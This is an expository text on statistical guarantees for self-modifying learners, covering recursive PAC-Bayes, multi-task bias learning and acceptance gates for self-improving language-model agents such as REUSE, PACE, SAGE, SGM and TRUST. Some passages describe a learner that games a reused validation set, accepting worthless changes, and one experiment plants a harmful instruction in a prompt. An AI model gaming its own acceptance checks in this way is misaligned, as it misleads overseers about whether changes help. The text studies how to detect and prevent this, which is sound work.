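Splitting the data discards information about how well the learner tested its prior. The bound uses only the examples in the second part, so its sample size is the same whether the prior came from ten examples or 30,000. If a learner improves its prior over many rounds, only the last batch enters the bound. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to keep the evidence from earlier rounds.

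Let $R(Q)$ be the average risk of hypotheses drawn from $Q$, and let $\gamma$ be a number between 0 and 1. The method splits the risk of the new distribution $Q$ into its excess over a scaled-down risk of the prior $P$, and that scaled-down risk itself:

$$R(Q) = \big[R(Q) - \gamma R(P)\big] + \gamma R(P).$$

The last term contains a risk of the same kind as the left-hand side, so we can split it again. The learner divides its sample into parts $S_1, \dots, S_T$ and begins with a distribution $Q_0$ that it fixed before seeing any data. It learns $Q_1$ from $S_1$, then $Q_2$ from $S_1$ and $S_2$, and so on. Each distribution serves as the prior for the next. If $E_t$ is an upper bound on the excess at stage $t$, the bound $B_t$ on the risk of $Q_t$ is

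$$B_t = E_t + \gamma_t B_{t-1}.$$

This approach uses more of the data than a plain split because each term can use all the data that its prior does not depend on. The starting distribution $Q_0$ does not depend on the data, so the learner can compute $B_1$ on the entire sample, even though it used only $S_1$ to find $Q_1$. At stage $t$, the prior $Q_{t-1}$ depends only on the parts before $S_t$, so $E_t$ can use $S_t$ and all later parts. With 60,000 examples split into two halves, the bound on $Q_1$ uses all 60,000 and the bound on the excess of $Q_2$ uses the second half. In a plain split, the bound would not use the first half.

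The excess often varies little, which also helps. With $\gamma = 1/2$, an example contributes $-1/2$ if only the new hypothesis gets it right, 0 if both do, $1/2$ if neither does, and 1 if only the old one does. When both hypotheses are right on most examples, most contributions are 0, and the average is easier to estimate. Seldin, who helped to develop the method, warns that basic PAC-Bayes bounds are "blind" to variance and would not benefit from this. Wu and colleagues therefore write the four-valued contribution as a weighted sum of three yes-or-no quantities and bound each one separately.

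The experiments tested the method with small neural networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, each with 60,000 training images. The images were split across eight stages, in parts of 469, 469, 937, 1,875, 3,750, 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000, so early stages could learn a rough prior from few images and every term in the bound still had at least 30,000. The experiments compared this method with a fixed prior, an even split of the data, and an even split that also bounds the excess loss over a single reference hypothesis.

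| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion MNIST test error | Fashion MNIST bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prior | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Even split | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Even split with excess loss | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, 4 stages | 10.9% | 20.3% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Recursive, 8 stages | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

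With only two stages, the recursive bound is much looser than the even split with excess loss, because half of the first stage's bound enters the result and that bound includes the full divergence from an uninformed prior. With eight stages, the first bound on MNIST is 61.2%, but it enters the last one with a weight of only 1/128. Later updates also move the distribution less, from about 2,700 bits of divergence at the second stage to about 26 at the eighth.

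Much of the improvement on MNIST comes from better predictors. The gap between bound and test error is 6.1 percentage points for the recursive method with eight stages and 4.1 for the even split with excess loss. On Fashion MNIST the recursive method's gap is slightly smaller, at 5.0 points against 5.7. An ordinary test on 10,000 fresh images would bound the risk of the best MNIST predictor at about 11%, so held-out data is still useful. The advantage of recursion is that the learner can train on every example and still have a valid bound.

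The gains shrink as stages are added. On MNIST, the bound on the excess is 7.4% at the last stage. If that excess bound stayed at 7.4% and $\gamma$ remained at $1/2$, adding more stages could not bring the total bound below 14.8%.

For a self-modifying learner, each $Q_t$ can represent its inductive bias after another revision. The learner may revise its bias after every batch and keep the confidence it gained from earlier batches, but it can't go back and adjust $Q_{t-1}$ using $S_t$. It must also choose $\gamma_t$ using only earlier batches, or pick it from a list fixed in advance and accept a looser bound. Wu and colleagues divide $\delta$ equally among a known number of stages. A learner that doesn't know how often it will revise itself could give each successive stage a smaller share of $\delta$, as in structural risk minimisation.

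They leave open how well the bound works when data arrive over time and the learner can't choose the sizes of the parts. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) restates the theorem for general losses and applies it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

### Learning a bias from many tasks

Data from one task can only show which bias suits that task. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) remarks that adjusting a bias for a fixed set of problems is just ordinary learning with a richer hypothesis class, some components of which are labelled "bias". The learner gains something new if it can transfer the bias to tasks it hasn't seen.

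Baxter assumes an environment, which is a probability distribution over tasks. In a handwriting environment, one task might be to tell the letter A from all other characters, and another to do the same for B. The learner starts with a family of hypothesis classes and looks for a class that suits the whole environment. For instance, each class might first straighten and centre the image in its own way. The loss of a class $H$ is the lowest risk that any of its members achieves on a task, averaged over the environment:

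$$\mathrm{er}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\Big[\inf_{h \in H} R_{\text{task}}(h)\Big].$$

The learner can't observe this, so it draws $N$ tasks from the environment and $m$ examples of each. It then computes $\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(H)$, the average over tasks of the lowest empirical risk in $H$. Baxter proves that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every class in the family satisfies $\mathrm{er}(H) \le \widehat{\mathrm{er}}(H) + \varepsilon$, provided that $N$ and $m$ are both at least $64/\varepsilon^2$ and that

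$$N \ge \frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8C_1}{\delta}, \qquad m \ge \frac{256}{N\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8C_2}{\delta}.$$

Here $C_1$ is the number of representatives needed to approximate every class in the family, judged by the best risk each class achieves on a task. $C_2$ is the same number for lists of $N$ hypotheses, one per task, where every list comes from a single class. The first condition requires the learner to see enough tasks to know the environment, and the second requires it to see enough examples to know each task, so more examples of one task, such as recognising the letter A, can't replace examples of other tasks.

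For a family of 1,000 classes, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first condition requires about 307,000 tasks. Most of that number comes from loose constants. If the learner knew the best risk of each class on each task exactly, about 500 tasks would suffice by Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound.

Once the learner has chosen a class, it needs only enough examples to learn a new task within that class. Without bias learning, it would have to consider every hypothesis in the union of the family's classes. This union is the learner's reachable family, and its capacity can be far larger than that of any single class.

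Shared features show how the cost per task can fall. Suppose that a network with $W$ weights turns each input into $k$ features and that every task adds its own final layer of $k+1$ weights. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ fixed, the number of examples that Baxter's bound requires per task grows in proportion to

$$k + 1 + \frac{W}{N}.$$

For $W = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, this expression is 10,011 for one task, 111 for 100 tasks and 12 for 10,000 tasks. Because the tasks share the features, the features' contribution per task shrinks towards zero as tasks are added, leaving only the contribution of each task's own final layer. For features that take only the values 0 and 1, Baxter proves a lower bound of the same form, so the pattern is not just an artefact of how the upper bound was proved.

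The saving applies in full to the tasks the learner has already seen. A guarantee for new tasks also requires the number of tasks to grow roughly as $W/\varepsilon^2$, which for this network and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is on the order of a million. In practice, far fewer tasks can be enough. Baxter describes an experiment in which he and Peter Bartlett trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then successfully used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

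The guarantee only bounds the average over the environment, so the risk may still be high on some tasks. If the average loss of a class is at most 5%, then under Markov's inequality its best hypothesis can still have a risk of 20% or more on up to a quarter of the tasks.

### A prior over priors

PAC-Bayes theory has its own version of this model, in which the learner learns a prior instead of a class. Before seeing any task, it fixes a hyper-prior $\mathcal{P}$, which is a distribution over priors. After seeing $N$ tasks, it chooses a hyper-posterior $\mathcal{Q}$ over priors and a distribution $Q_i$ over hypotheses for each task. Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, state a standard bound of this kind. For $m$ examples per task, the average risk over the $N$ tasks exceeds the average empirical risk by at most

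$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{Q}\|\mathcal{P}) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{Q}}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\|P) + \ln(4mN/\delta) + 1}{2mN}}.$$

The bound counts the shared prior once, through the first divergence, and a hypothesis for each task, so adding tasks can reduce the margin. For the learner with 20 edits, the edits take 6,000 bits. If they help equally with every task, each task then needs a hypothesis of 500 bits. With 10,000 examples per task, the margin is 0.48 for one task, 0.20 for ten and 0.14 for a hundred. It approaches 0.13 as more tasks are added, so with enough tasks, the invalid figure the learner would have reported on a single task by leaving out the edits becomes almost correct.

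When the empirical risks are small, another type of bound is much tighter. Bounds with a square root shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{mN}$. Fast-rate bounds can shrink in proportion to $1/(mN)$, but until recently they required every task to have the same number of examples. Zakerinia and Lampert removed this restriction. If task $i$ has $m_i$ examples, their bound is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_i \| R_i) \le D + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(2\sqrt{m_i}),$$

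where $D$ is the sum of all the divergences in the previous bound, $R_i$ and $\hat R_i$ are the risk and empirical risk of $Q_i$, and $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_i \| R_i)$ is the KL divergence between two biased coins with these error rates. If the 100 hypotheses in the example make no errors on their samples, this limits their average risk to 3.9%, whereas the square-root bound gives 14%.

Unequal samples are common, for example when a company trains a separate model for each customer. Zakerinia and Lampert show that the earlier proof technique can't do better than a rate set by the smallest sample. If nine customers supply 10,000 examples each and a tenth supplies 100, the tenth would limit the guarantee for all ten. Under the new bound, the risk of a model with plenty of data approaches its empirical risk, however little data the others have.

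Published methods don't always follow their theorems exactly. *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) learns a prior for predicting how systems change over time, and its bound allows for dependence between successive observations. Its training objective includes terms that are not in the theorem, and some of its experiments use settings that are more data-driven than the range for which it states the bound. These differences need not invalidate a PAC-Bayes guarantee, because the learner may find its distributions by any method, but they do mean that a low value of the training objective is not itself a bound on the risk.

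### Which guarantees carry over to a new task

The bounds for 100 tasks cover those 100 tasks. For a guarantee about a task that the learner hasn't met, we can treat each task as a single example and apply the PAC-Bayes bound to priors instead of hypotheses. The expected risk on a new task then exceeds the average risk on the old ones by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{Q}\|\mathcal{P}) + \ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

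The margin doesn't depend on the number of examples per task. For edits of 6,000 bits, it is vacuous with 100 tasks, 0.46 with 10,000, and 0.1 with about 208,000.

This guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same environment as the old ones. The assumption matters because, as Kirsch (2025) writes in *Automating AI Research*, most systems that learn how to learn adapt very quickly to tasks like those they trained on but generalise poorly to significantly different ones. Learning algorithms designed by people work across a much wider range of problems.

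A learner that waits for data from the new task doesn't need this assumption for a valid bound. An ordinary Occam or PAC-Bayes bound applies wherever the learned prior came from, because the prior was fixed before those data arrived. With 10,000 examples of the new task and a 500-bit hypothesis, the margin is 0.13. If the task is unlike anything in the old environment, the best hypothesis may take 20,000 bits in the learned language and the margin will be 0.83, but the bound will still be correct. The environment assumption supports only the forecast that the learned bias will be useful.

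### Rewriting the top level

Both models leave something fixed above the bias that the learner revises. In Baxter's model, this is the family of classes, and he calls the choice of family the learner's "hyper-bias". The learner can't narrow anything down if the family contains only the class of all functions, and no class will contain good solutions if they are all too small. Baxter argues that choosing a family is often far easier than choosing a class, though he admits it may look just as hard. A designer who doesn't know which features matter can still specify that some features should exist and let a large network find them.

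A self-modifying learner might also revise this level. Kirsch explores systems that can improve themselves without a fixed improvement procedure at the top. In PAC-Bayes terms, such a learner could rewrite its hyper-prior after seeing its tasks, and the problem of the one-bit name would then return one level up. Suppose it memorises random labels for 100 tasks in 100 tables, constructs a prior that gives each table a weight of 1/100, and rewrites the hyper-prior to give this prior a weight of 1/2. Each table now takes about 7 bits to encode. With 10,000 examples per task, the formula gives a margin of about 0.015 for predictors that are wrong half the time.

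As with the description language, the bound holds again if its complexity term includes the length of a description of the change. The learner describes the new hyper-prior in terms of the original one, and the description has to contain all 100 tables. The original hyper-prior therefore remains the fixed top level.

Alternatively, the learner can justify the change with data from many environments, each containing many tasks, such as handwriting, speech or medical diagnosis. If environments come from some fixed distribution, the learner can fit its hyper-prior to the environments it has seen and expect it to suit new ones, by the same argument as for tasks but with each environment as one example. A change of 1,000 bits to the hyper-prior requires about 35,000 environments for a margin of 0.1, and a million handwriting tasks count as only one environment. If each environment supplied 100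 tasks with 1,000 examples each, the learner would need 3.5 billion examples. It would also have a new fixed level, the distribution over hyper-priors with which it began.

Adding levels therefore always leaves a last one that is fixed, but no level has to stay fixed forever. A learner can freeze itself, draw a new sample and compute a bound, and then rewrite every level before it draws the next sample. Suppose it does this 100 times and divides $\delta$ among the bounds in the same shrinking shares as structural risk minimisation. For a hypothesis of 500 bits and 10,000 fresh examples per bound, the margin is 0.132 for the first bound and 0.134 for the hundredth. Dividing $\delta$ barely widens the margin, but the learner has used a million examples. If it had to divide a single sample of 10,000 among the 100 rewrites, each bound would rest on 100 examples and be vacuous.

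## Testing each change on validation data

Drawing new examples for every rewrite would take a lot of data, so most self-modifying learners reuse one validation set, a sample they don't train on, and accept a change if the new version scores better on it. The bound for a single hypothesis then covers only the first version they test, because later versions depend on earlier scores.

### How reuse destroys independence

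Suppose all labels are coin tosses, so every predictor has a risk of 50%. A learner writes 1,000 random predictors, tests each on the same 10,000 validation examples, and reverses the outputs of any that doesn't get more than half right. The predictors are now right on about 50.4% of the validation set on average. A majority vote of all 1,000 is right on about 60% of the validation set, but it is still wrong half the time on new examples.

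A union bound over 1,001 predictors would give a margin of 0.022, far less than the actual gap of 0.10. The bound fails because the combined predictor depends on the validation set and so was not on a list fixed in advance. The learner overfitted the validation set through 1,000 yes-or-no answers, without ever seeing a validation example.

Adaptive data analysis studies this problem, and Cynthia Dwork and colleagues laid much of its foundation in 2015. If $k$ questions are fixed in advance, the largest error in the answers grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$, as in the majority vote. Dwork and colleagues showed that adding noise to the answers slows this growth. The noise makes the answers differentially private, which limits how much the learner can adapt to accidents of the sample. In later refinements, the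 number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with $\sqrt k$ instead of $k$.

Their reusable holdout applies this idea to a validation set. For each question, it compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the validation data. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the validation set. Otherwise it returns the validation answer with added noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. The budget therefore limits how often the learner can overfit its training data. Questions on which it hasn't overfitted rarely use any of it. A related method for competition leaderboards, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it improves significantly on the last one.

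A self-modifying learner often needs only a yes-or-no answer on whether to keep a change, not a numerical score, so its acceptance rule can reveal less about the validation data and require more evidence.

### A validation margin and a capacity cap

The Two-Gate rule of Wang and colleagues allows any number of tests on one validation set, provided that a designer limits in advance which hypotheses the learner can reach. Before anyone looks at the validation set, the designer fixes a family $G$ of hypotheses with VC dimension at most $K$. The learner accepts a change only if the new hypothesis class lies inside $G$ and the new hypothesis has a clearly lower validation error $\hat R_V$ than the old one:

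$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}}) \le \hat R_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon + \tau).$$

Here $\tau$ is the smallest true improvement that the designer wants to guarantee. The number $\varepsilon$ is the uniform convergence margin for $G$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis in $G$ has a risk within $\varepsilon$ of its validation error. In that case,

$$R(h_{\text{new}}) \le \hat R_V(h_{\text{new}}) + \varepsilon \le \hat R_V(h_{\text{old}}) - \varepsilon - \tau \le R(h_{\text{old}}) - \tau.$$

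Every accepted change therefore lowers the true risk by at least $\tau$, and the failure probability doesn't grow with the number of changes. The learner may study its validation scores before designing the next change, because the bound covers every hypothesis in $G$. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues call for fresh data if proposals depend on validation results, but their proof doesn't require this as long as $G$, $K$, $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$ stay fixed.

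The margin $\varepsilon$ is of the order of $\sqrt{(K+\ln(1/\delta))/n}$. With the constant set to 1, a cap of $K = 50$, 10,000 validation examples and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.073, so the observed gain must exceed about 0.15 even if $\tau$ is zero. With the constants from Sutherland's version of the capacity bound, the threshold would be about 0.53.

If the learner starts with a validation error of 40%, it can accept at most two changes, because the threshold requires each to lower the error by at least 0.146. An unlucky sample can also make a real gain look smaller, so a change is certain to pass only if its true gain is at least 0.29. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would take about 530,000 validation examples.

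The cap on VC dimension must apply to the whole family of classes the learner can reach, rather than to each new class separately, because many classes of VC dimension 1 can together shatter every set. The threshold rules multiplied by different memorising functions are one example. If the whole family had infinite VC dimension, no learner could PAC-learn it anyway.

If the learner always picks the hypothesis with the lowest training error in its current class, the rule also guarantees that its final hypothesis performs nearly as well as the best one in its final class. The guarantee doesn't compare that class with the rest of $G$, so the class may still contain no good hypothesis.

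### Counting decision histories

The majority vote depended on 1,000 answers. With fewer answers, a learner can adapt less to the validation set, however rich its hypotheses are.

Suppose that a learner submits 50 candidates in turn, and that the only response to each is "accept" or "reject". Its starting program, training data and random seed don't depend on the validation set. These determine the first candidate. The second can be one of two, depending on the first answer, the third can be one of four, and so on. In total there are $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{49}$ possible candidates, which is less than $2^{50}$. This list exists before anyone uses the validation data, so the union bound applies. With 10,000 validation examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is

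$$\sqrt{\frac{50\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2\times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.043.$$

With 95% confidence, no candidate's risk exceeds its validation error by more than 0.043. This holds without any capacity cap, so the candidates may be huge networks or memorised tables.

The result is an Occam bound in which the codeword for a candidate is the list of answers that led to it. Anyone who has the decoder, which is the learner's starting program, training data and seed, can replay the run from the answers and recover the candidate. The codeword is therefore at most 50 bits long, even if the candidate's program is a million bits long. For the majority vote, 1,000 answers give a margin of 0.19, which covers the gap of 0.10.

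The bound assumes that the learner receives no information about the validation data beyond the 50 decisions. A score on 10,000 examples can take 10,001 values, or about 13.3 bits, so giving the learner its exact scores raises the margin to 0.15. Rounding them to whole percentages lowers it to 0.11. If the learner receives a list of the examples it got wrong, a single list can carry 10,000 bits, which raises the margin to 0.59. The validation examples must also be absent from everything else the learner uses, including the training text of any language model that proposes changes.

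Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, build a system called REUSE on this principle. Since learners usually reject most proposals, REUSE gives more weight to histories with few acceptances. Suppose the learner submits $K$ candidates per round and has accepted $p$ changes before round $t$. There are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ such histories, and REUSE gives each comparison the share

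$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

of the total error probability $\alpha$. The shares add up to at most $\alpha$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every change accepted during the run is therefore a true improvement. If a learner has accepted three changes in 199 rounds of eight candidates, this scheme uses about 29 bits to identify the history. Listing 199 decisions with nine possible outcomes each would take 631.

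REUSE tests candidates by pairing. It runs the current version and the candidate on the same examples and counts only those on which exactly one of them is right. If the candidate is no better, its wins should look like heads from a fair coin or worse. Pairing removes the noise that comes from some examples being harder than others. The smallest gain that the test reliably detects is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}},$$

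where $d$ is the share of examples on which one version is right and the other wrong. At round 200, after three acceptances and with $d = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 2.8 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 6.3 for 2,000.

Sun and colleagues also prove that, for a natural class of threshold rules, the required evidence must grow with the number of acceptances at about this rate. Their proof constructs a learner that attaches a random, worthless feature to each small but real improvement. Each acceptance reveals that the validation set happens to favour the attached feature. After enough acceptances, the learner combines the favoured features into one candidate that scores well without any true gain, much as the majority vote did. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't rule out a rule that needs less evidence for pass-or-fail tests.

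Sun and colleagues had a language model propose up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that predicts the type of forest cover. They ran each acceptance rule 30 times with each size of validation set. They tested the accepted changes on 50,000 separate examples and called a change false if it did not improve the program's performance on them.

| Acceptance rule | Validation examples | Final gain (points) | Accepted per run | False, all 30 runs |
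|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 2,000 | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| 5% test of each candidate | 2,000 | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 5% divided among all 1,600 tests | 2,000 | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Highest score | 10,000 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| 5% test of each candidate | 10,000 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
| 5% divided among all 1,600 tests | 10,000 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
| REUSE | 10,000 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

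REUSE accepted no false changes and lost almost nothing in final performance. Dividing the 5% equally also prevented false acceptances, although that rule does not account for reuse. With 2,000 examples it was much too cautious, but the comparison is not entirely fair because only REUSE let the language model improve a draft on development data before submitting it. A draft that combines several small gains is easier to tell from noise, which may explain much of the difference.

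### Testing by betting

These paired tests use a fixed number of examples. If a learner checks such a test repeatedly and stops as soon as it passes, the stated error probability is wrong. E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the candidate is no better than the current version. By Markov's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the e-value reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$, so a value of 20 justifies accepting the candidate at the 5% level.

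We can construct e-values by betting. The tester starts with wealth 1 and looks at validation examples one by one, skipping those on which both versions are right or both are wrong. On each remaining example, it bets a fraction $\lambda$ of its wealth on the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda$ and a loss by $1-\lambda$. If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1.

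This remains true if the tester decides when to stop by looking at its wealth. If it stops as soon as its wealth reaches 20, its expected wealth when it stops is still at most 1, so its wealth can reach 20 in at most 5% of cases. This bound is Ville's inequality. A sequence of e-values whose expected value is at most 1 under any such stopping rule is called an e-process.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses this test with $\lambda = 1/2$. Eight wins in a row raise the wealth to 25.6, which is enough for PACE to accept the candidate. A candidate that loses once needs ten wins. PACE can therefore accept an obvious improvement after few examples.

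The experiments used small language models that edited their own prompts, with 40 school mathematics problems for validation. In one setting, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that the model could remove for a large gain. The usual rule, which keeps any change that raises the score, accepted at least three changes per run on average, and 30–42% of them were false. PACE accepted only the removal in all five runs. In a setting with no large gain to find, PACE accepted almost nothing, while the usual rule accepted 13–21 changes per run and left the most fragile model 4.9 percentage points worse.

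The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so PACE could accept an average of ten out of 200 useless candidates. The limit also assumes that the bets are fair, which may not hold when a candidate depends on earlier results from the same 40 problems. A candidate that had memorised the answers to those problems would win every bet. Ville's inequality keeps the limit valid no matter when testing stops, but not if the candidate was fitted to the validation set. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover this case and treats the effect of reusing the problems as an empirical question.

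Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use a fixed-size paired test for agents that edit a document of instructions for themselves. An edit can raise the average score while breaking tasks that the agent could already do, so SAGE may count each loss as $\lambda \ge 1$ wins. If the candidate has $w$ wins and $\ell$ losses, the test computes

$$p = P\Big(\mathrm{Bin}\big(w+\ell,\ \tfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\big) \ge w\Big),$$

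the chance of at least $w$ wins if wins and losses only just balance. With $\lambda = 1$, five wins and three losses give $p = 0.36$, and eight wins without a loss give 0.004. With $\lambda = 2$, eight straight wins give 0.039. SAGE also rejects an edit that breaks more than a set share of the validation tasks the agent currently solves.

With DeepSeek-V4, edits accepted because they raised the average score broke 36.5% of previously solved tasks on the LiveMath benchmark and 42.8% on OfficeQA. SAGE reduced both figures to zero. A gate that rejected every edit would also break no tasks, so the final scores matter more. SAGE had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of five benchmarks and four models, and on LiveMath it raised the score from 34.15 to 48.78. Like PACE, SAGE tests each candidate edit separately and does not correct for the number of candidates or for reuse of the validation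 data.

### New data for every candidate

A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test, in a method called SGM. The learner can develop a candidate change in any way, and SGM then freezes it. SGM reserves a share $\alpha_k$ of the total error probability $\delta$ for the $k$-th test and only then collects new examples for it. With $\alpha_k = \delta/(k(k+1))$, the shares add up to at most $\delta$, so the probability of ever accepting a useless change is at most $\delta$. Failed tests also use up their shares, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

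This guarantee needs no capacity cap. Each candidate is fixed before SGM draws the data to test it, as in a single final test on fresh examples, so the size of the candidate's class doesn't matter. The union bound then covers the sequence of tests. The polynomial program could therefore raise its degree without limit, and the coding agent could keep inventing edits.

The guarantee is expensive in data. With a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, a candidate with a true gain of $\mu$ passes with probability at least $1-\beta$ if the number of new examples exceeds

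$$\frac{2}{\mu^2}\Big(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\Big)^2.$$

For a gain of two percentage points, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the test requires about 59,000 examples for the first candidate and 126,000 for the hundredth. Testing 100 candidates this way would take about 11 million examples. A betting test can stop earlier, especially if the two versions rarely disagree.

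SGM doesn't guarantee that the learner will improve, since rejecting every candidate would satisfy its guarantee. If a learner with unlimited capacity keeps proposing tables that memorise its training data, the tests will almost certainly reject them all and the learner will keep its starting hypothesis. Testing on new data keeps the error estimates valid without a cap on capacity, but it doesn't restore the PAC guarantee that enough data will lead to a good hypothesis.

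The new examples must come from the source on which the learner is meant to perform well. Wu, Yin and colleagues show that fresh random draws from a fixed pool also give a valid test, even if some items have appeared before, but this tests only accuracy on the pool. A candidate that memorised the pool would correctly pass, because it is more accurate there. Their demonstration on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs, used this kind of test. SGM accepted one network and rejected the next candidate, which the learner had trained starting from the accepted one.

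The learner must also adopt only what it tested. If it lowers its learning rate and the resulting network passes, the test supports keeping that network but gives little evidence about the new learning rate. To justify a new training rule, the learner has to compare fresh training runs under the old and new rules, because a better predictor doesn't necessarily come from a better way of learning.

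### Limiting the share of harmful changes

SGM and REUSE limit the probability of even one false acceptance, so they demand more and more evidence as a run goes on. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a more permissive goal. Their system, TRUST, limits the false evolution rate, which is the expected share of accepted changes that lower performance by at least a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

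$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{harmful changes accepted}}{\max(\text{changes accepted},\, 1)}\right] \le q.$$

Each acceptance makes the next test easier to pass, because one error is a smaller share of a larger set of accepted changes. Suppose that TRUST divides a budget of $q = 0.1$ equally among 20 rounds. The first candidate needs an e-value of 200, but a candidate tested after three acceptances needs only 50. TRUST also asks a language model to judge each candidate before its test and gives promising candidates more of the budget.

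The tolerance means that small losses can add up. Ten accepted changes could each lower performance by slightly less than $\varepsilon$ without any of them counting as harmful. Wu, Yin and colleagues cite earlier research on this kind of gradual decline, known as bio-creep, in medical prediction models.

TRUST draws its validation tasks from a fixed pool and returns them after each round, so it must also allow for reuse. On each task, it measures the difference between the two versions' scores, which lies between −1 and 1. A harmful candidate has an expected difference of at most $-\varepsilon$ on new tasks. TRUST assumes that reuse can raise this to at most $-\varepsilon + 2\beta$ on reused tasks, so it requires correspondingly stronger results there.

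The guarantee depends on $\beta$, which the designer chooses. With the largest value that TRUST permits, the assumption is always true, but a task that is certain to be a repeat cannot add evidence. With a smaller value, a harmful candidate that memorised the reused tasks could exceed the assumed limit and pass.

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST with two language models on three question-answering and programming benchmarks. When the gate accepted every change with a higher score, on average 45.59% of the accepted changes were no better than the versions they replaced. TRUST reduced this to 2.78%. It also reduced the largest fall in performance during a run from an average of 4.96 percentage points to 0.05. TRUST's average final gain was 24.84 points, higher than with the other statistical gates they tried.

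The table uses an error level of 5% for every system and a run with 200 harmful candidates. For TRUST, harmful means a loss of at least $\varepsilon$.

| System | What it limits | Harmful candidates accepted | Condition on the validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Gate | Any false acceptance | 5% chance of one or more | Every candidate lies in a capped family fixed in advance |
| SGM | Any false acceptance | 5% chance of one or more | New examples for every candidate |
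| REUSE | Any false acceptance | 5% chance of one or more | The learner sees only decisions |
| TRUST | Share of harmful acceptances | 5% chance of one or more | Reuse adds no more than the assumed bias |
| PACE | False acceptance of one candidate | Up to 10 on average | No candidate depends on the examples that test it |
| SAGE | False acceptance of one candidate | Up to 10 on average | No candidate depends on the examples that test it |

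In this run, TRUST is as strict as SGM and REUSE because accepting even one candidate would make the harmful share 100%. It is more permissive only when some candidates are good.

### Does reuse cause much harm in practice?

Experience with public benchmarks suggests that these precautions may be excessive. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections whose test sets researchers had reused for years. Accuracy was 3–15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11–14% lower on the new ImageNet images. But models that did better on the old sets generally did better on the new ones, and Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to reuse. That year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined over a hundred machine learning competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Sun and colleagues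 accept that reuse often does less damage than worst-case theory predicts, and also cite 2026 work on AI research agents in support.

Their own experiment partly supports the objection. With 2,000 validation examples, the highest-score rule overstated the final gain by only 0.43 percentage points, and its final predictor was as good as REUSE's. Yet about 19% of the changes the rule accepted brought no improvement. A reused test set can therefore give a nearly correct score for the finished system even when many of the decisions that produced it were wrong.

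Those wrong decisions can do more harm to self-improving agents than to researchers comparing finished models. An agent may choose among hundreds of small edits using only a few dozen validation tasks, and it builds each new version on the last. In the experiments with PACE, TRUST and SAGE, accepting every edit that scored higher led to lower accuracy, temporary drops of several points or much lower final scores. Experience with large public benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely reuse a small validation set.

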